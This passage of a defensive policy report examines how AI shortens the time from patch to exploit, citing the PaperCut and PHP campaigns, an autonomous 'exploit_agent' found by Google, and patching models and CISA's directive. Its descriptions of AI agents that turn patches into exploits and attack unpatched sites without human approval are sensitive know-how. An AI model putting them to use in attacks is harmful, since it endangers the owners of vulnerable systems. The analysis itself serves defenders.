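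It is less clear how much of the exploit the model devised. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that attacks on PaperCut customers had begun by 27 August. The security company watchTowr saw other attackers combining the two flaws early on 31 August, before this attacker had created a workspace. This attacker also searched the internet for published exploits. The model may therefore have worked out the attack from the patch or adapted somebody else's. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly saved human effort and did not contribute a new technique. In 2024, GPT-4 could already exploit many web flaws from public descriptions, so this campaign is notable for its speed and scale.

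The exploit also failed often on real servers. Blackpoint recovered the attacker's analysis of 291 failed targets from 1 September. In 161 cases, the attack reached its last step but the expected output never appeared. In 56 cases, PaperCut did not accept a necessary settings change. In another 60, the attacker's commands ran but could not create an administrator account, sometimes because the server didn't use Windows. These failures fit the argument that an exploit has to suit its exact target.

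However, the attacker could tolerate failure. The campaign's software sorted failures by cause and could repeat unfinished attacks for up to 100 rounds. This approach suits an attacker with hundreds of poorly watched servers to target, not one with a single chance against a closely watched network. The agents also made mistakes that might worry a more cautious attacker. GreyNoise counted 20 of the 440 systems in countries on the attacker's list of places to avoid.

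### The PHP flaws

In the PHP case, AI helped researchers with a difficult exploit, but AI's role in the attacks is unknown. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since at least 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026). They had seen no practical way to exploit it, and work on a fix had stalled. In August 2026, researchers at Calif and elsewhere found one with AI's help, and the maintainers published patches on 21 October.

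CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, reported that somebody had already tried to use the flaws on 17 October. Amazon observed one attempt against a decoy server from an address on a commercial anonymity network, and inferred from this that the sender was malicious. It doesn't know how the sender learned about the flaws. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* points out that there is no evidence that AI explains the attempt. A model might have helped the attacker find the flaws independently, but a leak from someone who knew about the coming patches would explain the attempt equally well.

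On 11 August, 67 days before that attempt, Calif had told PHP's maintainers about its attack. This interval doesn't measure how far attackers lagged in skill, because they had no patch to study and most had no reason to look at this part of PHP. The first attempt also might not have worked on a real website.

Once the patches were public, attackers made millions of attempts, but few were confirmed to have succeeded. The security company Sophos reported a breach at a customer and then withdrew the report, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security attributes the attackers' limited success partly to randomised memory addresses. He says most of the public exploits, many written with AI, don't work reliably on real systems.

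The flaws remained dangerous despite that protection. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, built an exploit that worked on several versions of PHP with a common memory defence switched on. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* describes how attackers also ran code on decoy servers with settings that made the attack easier. It reported no known breaches by late October, though victims often take weeks or months to confirm one. The evidence so far suggests that many attackers could obtain an exploit for a difficult memory flaw within hours of the patch, but few could make it reliable.

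### Agents that turn patches into attacks

In November Google reported that it had found an attacker's system, called exploit_agent, on a server left open to the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that the system connects to several language models, including some on the operator's own computers. It compares popular web software before and after each security fix, writes an exploit for the repaired flaw and, without needing anyone's approval, uses it against sites that haven't updated. Google said it had not previously seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in without a human involved.

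Google's researchers observed the software, along with a store of stolen data and records suggesting an interest in French media and education websites. The data may not have come from exploit_agent's own exploits, since the server also held scripts for guessing passwords. The find shows that an attacker had automated the whole process, but not how often it succeeded. Google also cautions that many AI-written exploits don't work, according to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026). Attacks by agents can be easier to detect, because they may produce heavy traffic and distinctive traces in code.

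The evidence that AI was involved was weaker in an earlier case. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. Its researchers inferred this from the structure of the script, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). The exploit used a logic error in a system administration tool to let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check, which is very different from taking over a browser. Google may have stopped the planned attacks before they started.

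Amazon has more direct evidence of agents at work. Between 3 October and 5 November, its decoys received requests from agents using ARTEX, a freely available tool for testing security. Moses reports that the requests contained the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns, so AI agents almost certainly took part, though they may have used exploits that people had written.

### Why attackers leave most flaws unused

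Attackers still use very few new flaws, even if exploits are becoming cheaper to develop. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI, drawn from a list kept at Berkeley and his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic. Attackers were confirmed to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which he compares with a rate of 1.4% for all flaws in the first half of 2026. He concludes that flaws found by AI are not inherently more likely to attract attackers.

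This count covers flaws that AI found, whoever exploited them. It doesn't show how many exploits AI wrote, and it leaves out AI-driven attacks on flaws that people found.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things. To get 1.4%, Garrity divided the 495 flaws with newly confirmed exploitation by the number of flaws published in the same six months. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). So at most 347 were published in those six months, or about 1% of all flaws published then. If most of the AI-discovered flaws were also recent, attackers may have used them slightly more often than other flaws of the same age. Fourteen cases are too few to tell, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

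The 1.3% will probably rise as well, because attackers often exploit flaws months or years after publication. Even among the exploited flaws, the median delay was 80 days. For the same reason, it means little that attackers had used only one of the flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Of more than 23,000 reported findings, Garrity could trace only 126 to published vulnerabilities.

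Still, there is no reason to expect attackers ever to use most flaws, however cheap exploits become. An attacker's expected profit from a flaw is roughly *Npv* − *E* − *F*, where *N* is the number of vulnerable systems within reach, *p* is the share the attacker can break into and *v* is the average value of each break-in. *E* is the cost of the exploit, and *F* is all other costs, such as finding targets, running servers, turning access into money and the risk of arrest. The next table uses invented figures to show what happens when AI cuts the cost of an exploit from $20,000 to $200.

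| Vulnerable software | Expected income (*Npv*) | Other costs (*F*) | Profit with a $20,000 exploit | Profit with a $200 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular website software | $200,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 | $169,800 |
| A less common server program | $40,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 | $9,800 |
| A program that rarely faces the internet | $2,000 | $30,000 | −$48,000 | −$28,200 |

Suppose that, of every 1,000 flaws, 10 are worth attacking at the current cost of an exploit, another 10 would be worth attacking if exploits were a hundred times cheaper, and 980 wouldn't be worth attacking even then. Making exploits a hundred times cheaper would double the number of flaws worth attacking, from 10 to 20, but 98% would still go unused. A low rate of use is therefore compatible with a large increase in attacks, and it isn't evidence that models are bad at writing exploits.

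Attackers seem to concentrate on software with many reachable users. Content management systems, which run websites, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's count. Other factors also appear to limit what attackers do after they break in. The PaperCut attacker left many compromised systems alone for days, and GreyNoise attributes those delays to inaction rather than difficulty in going further.

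Some attackers don't need an exploit. Between January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls. Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reports that Amazon saw no exploitation of a FortiGate vulnerability. AWS traced the access to weak credentials. As long as weak passwords remain common, better exploit development adds little to what such an attacker can do.

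AI can also reduce the other work an attack requires, as it did when the PaperCut agents sorted targets and repaired their own tools. Google's later count suggests that exploitation is growing, mostly through flaws that were already public. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) reports that Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, so exploited N-days must have risen from about 2.5 to 7. The trend matters more than the totals, because Google tracks far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, which counted 495 in six months, or more than 80 a month. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits. But the number of flaws disclosed each month also doubled between January and August, which gave attackers many more known flaws to choose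 from even without better tools.

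## What the forecasts imply for defensive planning

Organisations have to set patching schedules and security budgets before anyone knows how long AI's lag in exploit development will last. Models may soon build exploits for most software within hours of a patch, or they may keep finding flaws much faster than they can exploit them, at least in well-protected software. Planners can work out what each defensive measure would achieve under both forecasts.

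An organisation may need a different forecast for each kind of software it uses. If an attacker can exploit a flaw in its website with a single request, there is no lag to plan around, but the browsers and phones its staff use have defences that still slow down the best models.

### How faster exploits change exposure

In the simplest model, an organisation is exposed from when an exploit exists until it installs the patch. The length of exposure is the time from the patch's publication to its installation, minus the time from publication to the exploit's completion, or zero if the organisation patches first.

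| Days exposed | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes half a day |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation patches in 7 days | 0 | 6.5 |
| Organisation patches in 43 days | 13 | 42.5 |

If an exploit takes 30 days to develop, the fast patcher is never exposed and could safely spend another three weeks on testing. If it takes half a day, the fast patcher is exposed for almost the whole week it takes to patch, so its protection depended entirely on the lag. The slow patcher's exposure more than triples, from 13 days.

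Faster exploit development also makes faster patching more valuable. Cutting patching time from seven days to three removes four days of exposure if an exploit takes half a day to develop, but none if it takes 30 days.

Both exploit times are realistic. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview built its eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours.

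Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations, gives a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as already exploited, down from 38%. Since most of these flaws have no completion date, the median presumably covers only those that organisations finished fixing, and the typical delay is longer. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for the research, so the sample is large (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). According to The Hacker News's report on the same study, even the best performers closed only 30–40% of known exploited flaws in the first week.

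Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, comes close to the seven-day case. Xiao and colleagues report that a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices in a fleet, and that the service forces a restart only on day 11. If a fix requires a restart, a user who keeps postponing the restart is exposed for 10.5 days to an exploit developed in half a day.

Averages hide large differences between kinds of equipment. *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders*, from the security company Tenable, gives the time organisations take to fix half of their vulnerable systems as 36 days for Windows and 369 days for network appliances. If organisations fix a constant share of the remaining systems each day, cutting the exploit time from 30 days to half a day raises the average Windows system's exposure from 29 days to 51. The average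 appliance's exposure rises from 503 days to 532, or about 6%. A short lag therefore increases exposure by the largest proportion where organisations patch fairly promptly. Appliances were already exposed for more than a year on average, so they need attention under either forecast.

The model leaves out several important factors. Attackers may be able to study a fix before users can install it, because open-source projects often publish the corrected code before releasing the update. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues tested, the median wait between the public fix and the release was 19 days. If an attacker built an exploit within half a day of the public fix, a user who installed the update a week after its release would be exposed for 25.5 days. Fast patching can't prevent zero-day attacks, which begin before a fix exists, but it can end them sooner.

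The model also overstates danger in some respects. Attackers never use most flaws, and their exploits often fail on real systems. A break-in is possible on any day of exposure, but its likelihood depends on the system and on who wants to attack it.

### What each plan costs if it is wrong

An organisation that expects a short lag should assume that an exploit exists on the day a patch appears. It would pay people to patch or block flaws at any hour, and it would take systems off the internet where it could. If the lag turns out to be long, it wastes much of that money and suffers outages from patches it didn't test properly.

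An organisation that expects a lasting lag would keep its regular testing and monthly maintenance, while finding and removing flaws before many attackers can exploit them. If it is wrong, it leaves published flaws open for weeks to anyone with a capable model. That mistake is harder to correct than patching too quickly, because an organisation can slow its patching later but can't take back stolen data.

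The next table uses invented figures for one organisation. The totals include the cost of the plan and the expected losses from break-ins.

| Plan | Extra cost per year | Total if the lag lasts | Total if the lag is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch everything monthly | $0 | $200,000 | $900,000 |
| Patch everything within three days | $300,000 | $450,000 | $650,000 |
| Patch the most dangerous flaws within three days and the rest monthly | $50,000 | $220,000 | $500,000 |

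Patching everything within three days beats monthly patching only if the chance of a short lag is above 50%. Quickly patching only the most dangerous flaws beats monthly patching once that chance exceeds about 5%, and it beats patching everything quickly under both forecasts. So two planners could disagree strongly about how likely a short lag is and still choose the same plan.

The result depends on whether defenders can identify the flaws that carry most of the risk. Attackers favour software with many reachable users, which helps defenders decide which patches to rush. If attackers chose flaws at random, rushing a small share of patches would prevent little harm.

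### Faster releases and temporary protection

Software makers can shorten the wait for a patch by releasing updates more often. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. A fix finished at a random time waits about 15 days on average for a monthly release and 3.5 days for a weekly one. Attackers can read Firefox's public code during that wait, so the change could cut the average exposure by more than 11 days.

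Frequent releases help only people who install them. Firefox downloads updates in the background and needs only a restart, but medical devices and industrial equipment often have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the manufacturer can change. Their owners may wait months to install a fix, however frequent the releases. Isolating such equipment from other networks protects it under both forecasts.

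An organisation that isn't ready to patch can also block an attack by restricting access to the vulnerable page, switching off a feature or adding a firewall rule that rejects the dangerous request. Itai Goldman, a co-founder of Miggo Security, argues for this in SC Media, citing an experiment from May 2026. Drupal, which makes website software, had announced that a critical patch was coming. Goldman's team used Claude Code to watch for it and had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch appeared, although a researcher had to step in when the model got stuck. He estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

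Goldman imagines a company that needs four days to test and install a patch but can block the attack in four hours. If an exploit were ready in 51 minutes, blocking the attack would cut the company's exposure from about 95 hours to a little over three. Patching time alone would not show this difference, so he recommends also recording how long it takes to make a system safe by any means.

A temporary firewall rule may miss variants of the attack if it is too narrow, or block customers if it is too broad. Goldman therefore advises testing the rule against the known exploit, variants of it and normal use. Temporary protection also suits web servers better than browsers, because users can't easily switch off a flawed JavaScript engine. If AI's lag in exploit development lasts, temporary protection would still be worth having for zero-days and for web flaws that are easy to exploit.

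### When rushed patches break systems

Critics of faster patching point out that a bad update can do as much damage as an attacker. A security vendor argues in The Hacker News that "taking production down to outrun an exploit is just a different outage". Goldman also warns against demanding impossible patching speeds, because a change to a live system may need a backup, a test on a copy and a way to undo it.

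Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is during the wait. Suppose three days of testing cuts the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and an outage costs $100,000. Testing saves $1,500 on average. If a break-in would cost $2 million and an internet-facing system has a 0.1% chance of one each day, three more days of exposure cost $6,000 on average, so the organisation should patch first. If the daily chance on an internal system is 0.005%, waiting costs only $300 on average, and testing first is the better choice.

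If no exploit will exist for a month, waiting three days to patch adds almost no risk, whether or not the system faces the internet. The forecast matters most for internet-facing systems, so even a very short lag doesn't justify rushing every patch. Temporary protection lowers the daily chance of a break-in, which makes it safer to test a patch before installing it. Large organisations can also install the patch on a few machines first, then extend it to the rest over several hours if nothing breaks.

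The objection is strongest where an outage could injure someone. A hospital might reasonably leave a flaw in a monitoring device unpatched for weeks if it can cut the device off from the internet and from most of the hospital's network.

### CISA's three-day deadline

The US government adopted a version of selective patching on 10 June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, applies to civilian federal agencies but not to national security systems. CISA gives AI as a reason, because attackers' use of it may shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. Agencies must ask four questions about each flaw:

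- Can untrusted people reach the affected system from a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does exploitation give total control of the system, or only partial control?

The CERT Coordination Center publishes the full decision table in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*. The table's 16 rows reduce to these rules, in which each "yes" counts as one condition, as does an answer of total control to the last question.

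| Conditions the flaw meets | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None, or total control alone | Next scheduled upgrade |
| Public exposure alone, automation alone, or automation with total control | 60 days |
| Known exploitation alone, or any other two conditions | 14 days |
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |

If attackers are already exploiting a flaw that gives total control and the three-day deadline applies, the agency must also check whether someone has broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance tells agencies to save the contents of a computer's memory before they patch, since switching the machine off would destroy that evidence.

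Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). If an exploit takes half a day to develop, a three-day deadline cuts the longest permitted exposure from 13.5–20.5 days to 2.5 days. CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could patch in three days. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade, CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

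The directive's three-day deadline applies even without known exploitation if a flaw is publicly exposed, can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker total control. But agencies don't necessarily act within three days of a patch's release. In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 October, eight days after PHP's maintainers published their patches, that CISA had set a deadline two days away. An agency could therefore have met the deadline after more than a week of exposure. The law firm Wiley, in Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, adds that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch, or attacks that begin before CISA lists the flaw.

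CISA also acknowledges that the directive focuses on systems at the edge of a network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) quotes the agency as explaining that intruders usually move through the interior using valid passwords and badly configured systems. Stronger login checks and barriers between parts of the network do more to limit that movement than fast patching, however quickly AI learns to write exploits.

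### Ratings that assume human effort

A shrinking exploitation lag matters under CISA's rules because deadlines depend partly on whether a flaw is automatable. A flaw counts as automatable if attackers can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. If better models make that possible for an exposed flaw that gives total control, the deadline drops from 14 days to three, even though the flaw hasn't changed. But someone has to update the rating, and VulnCheck found that only 45.8% of published flaws had the ratings CISA's directive relies on. Agencies have to judge the rest themselves.

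FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, now requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise (FedRAMP, 2026). This is a sensible default when experts' opinions of difficulty poorly predict what a model can do with a particular flaw. It also means providers don't have to wait for companies such as Microsoft to adjust their ratings for AI.

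If a provider treats every flaw as automatable, asking whether a flaw can be automated no longer helps to rank them. The provider then has to rank flaws by exposure, known exploitation and the degree of control. These criteria depend much less on how hard an exploit is to write, so they remain useful under both forecasts. Help Net Security also mentions EPSS, a score that estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days from real-world signals. Such a score can be slow to reflect a new kind of attacker.

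### Hardening software instead of racing to patch it

Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of exploitable flaws is a more durable defense. Developers can rewrite important components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most errors like use-after-free. They can also add mitigations that stop whole groups of exploits. For example, a hardware shadow stack keeps a protected record of the address each function should return to, so the processor can detect whether an attacker has changed that address.

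Hardening is attractive because it doesn't depend on defenders patching before attackers have a working exploit. If the lag is short, hardening reduces the number of flaws attackers can use in the hours after a patch is released. If the lag lasts, hard targets are probably the reason, and more hardening would help preserve it. Standard mitigations already stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits in ExploitGym.

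Yet a team with Mythos Preview's help bypassed Apple's MIE within a week, so a mitigation can't be the only protection for anything important. Rewriting old software in memory-safe languages takes years and can introduce new mistakes. These languages also don't prevent logic errors, such as the mix-up over requests in the WordPress attack, so an organisation whose main risk comes from web applications should expect less benefit from them than a browser maker should.

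### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Using AI to find and fix flaws is most useful if AI's exploit development continues to lag, because maintainers can then remove flaws while few attackers are able to use them. If the lag is short, the benefit depends much more on how quickly users update. A published fix protects everyone who installs it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. If a maintainer releases 50 fixes and most users don't install them for six weeks, attackers have that time to build exploits for any of the 50 flaws.

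People already have too little time to deal with vulnerability reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how backlogs led curl and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty to close their reward programmes. Citing Verizon, it adds that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than the year before and took longer to resolve them. More AI-generated findings would make this worse unless they come with reliable tests and patches.

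Patches from models still need review, since many stop a crash but break the program's intended behaviour. Models may be more immediately useful for checking which of an organisation's systems contain a flaw, or whether an installed patch blocks the exploit. These checks have clear answers and shorten the time that systems stay vulnerable.

### The dispute over disclosure

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately and give the maintainers up to 90 days to publish a patch before disclosing the flaw. When many companies distribute the same software, as with Linux, they may also agree to an embargo, during which they all prepare patches in secret.

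According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that the 90-day rule depends on four assumptions: probably nobody else has found the flaw, anyone who does will take a while, the vendor has a comfortable head start on a patch, and attackers then need days or weeks to turn that patch into an exploit.

Anand's experience in 2026 contradicted these assumptions. In April he reported a flaw that let people order from an online store without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If one in 20 people who find such a flaw would misuse it, the chance that a group of ten finders includes at least one who would is about 40%. He also took 30 minutes to build an exploit with a language model from patches for React, a popular web framework.

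His third example is a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, had agreed on a five-day embargo with the distributors. Within hours, other people independently found and published the same class of flaw, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reports using agents to find an exploit before the public patch "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). The software developer Simon Willison comments that existing open-source embargoes appear incompatible with such fast discovery.

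These are only a few striking cases, and a flaw that lets people get goods for free is easier to find and exploit than one in a browser. The cases also concern discovery more than exploitation. If several people can find the same flaw in a week, defenders can't rely on it staying secret, even if exploits remain hard to write. A lasting exploitation lag would protect users mainly after a flaw becomes known, by giving them time to install the patch.

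Anand wants vendors to treat critical reports as emergencies and researchers to set shorter deadlines. A shorter deadline helps if the maintainers can produce a patch sooner. If they can't, it gives attackers the details before users have a fix, as happened with Dirty Frag.

Maintainers propose changing how they work. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy suggests developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously and having network providers block attacks until users update. He also says that maintainers of small projects lack access to the strongest models. Developing fixes in private would keep attackers from reading them before release, but open-source projects rely on outsiders to review their code, and a hurried private fix may be wrong.

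Drupal's advance notice, another compromise, tells administrators when to be ready without describing the flaw. Goldman's team used the notice to prepare its attack, so advance notice favours defenders only if they can patch or block attacks within about an hour. For software with hard-to-exploit flaws and slow updates, a short embargo may still do more good than harm. Those in the embargo should have patches or temporary protection ready to release early, and end it as soon as anyone else appears to know about the flaw.

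### Signs that should change the plan

An organisation can start with selective fast patching and decide in advance what evidence would make it do more or less. The thresholds below are illustrative, and each organisation would need to adapt them to its own systems.

| Indicator | Trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Time from patch to working exploit for software it runs | Shorter than its own patching time in most recent cases | Put temporary protection in place before testing patches |
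| Open-weight models' exploit scores with mitigations on | One model matches Mythos Preview | Assume that ordinary criminals can exploit difficult flaws |
| Time for a model to defeat a new mitigation without expert help | Less than a month | Isolate important systems instead of relying on that mitigation |
| Attacks that begin before a patch exists | A rising share for two quarters | Move money from patching speed to isolation and detection |
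| Outages caused by patches | Cost exceeds the estimated losses from waiting | Restore testing, starting with internal systems |

Published averages of the time to exploit depend on which flaws are counted. The Hacker News cites a tracker called the Zero Day Clock, which puts the average for 2026 at less than 24 hours, down from about 53 days in 2024. But Garrity found a median delay of 80 days for the AI-discovered flaws that attackers had exploited. A planner should therefore follow one source over time and give most weight to flaws in software the organisation uses.

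An exploit that works in a laboratory is also a weaker trigger than one that works against default settings on machines its author has never seen. If public exploits for memory flaws keep failing on such machines for months after each patch, an organisation can safely return some of the patches it installs within three days to the regular schedule. It should keep the fast schedule for exposed web software, where attackers have already compromised hundreds of systems within days of a patch.
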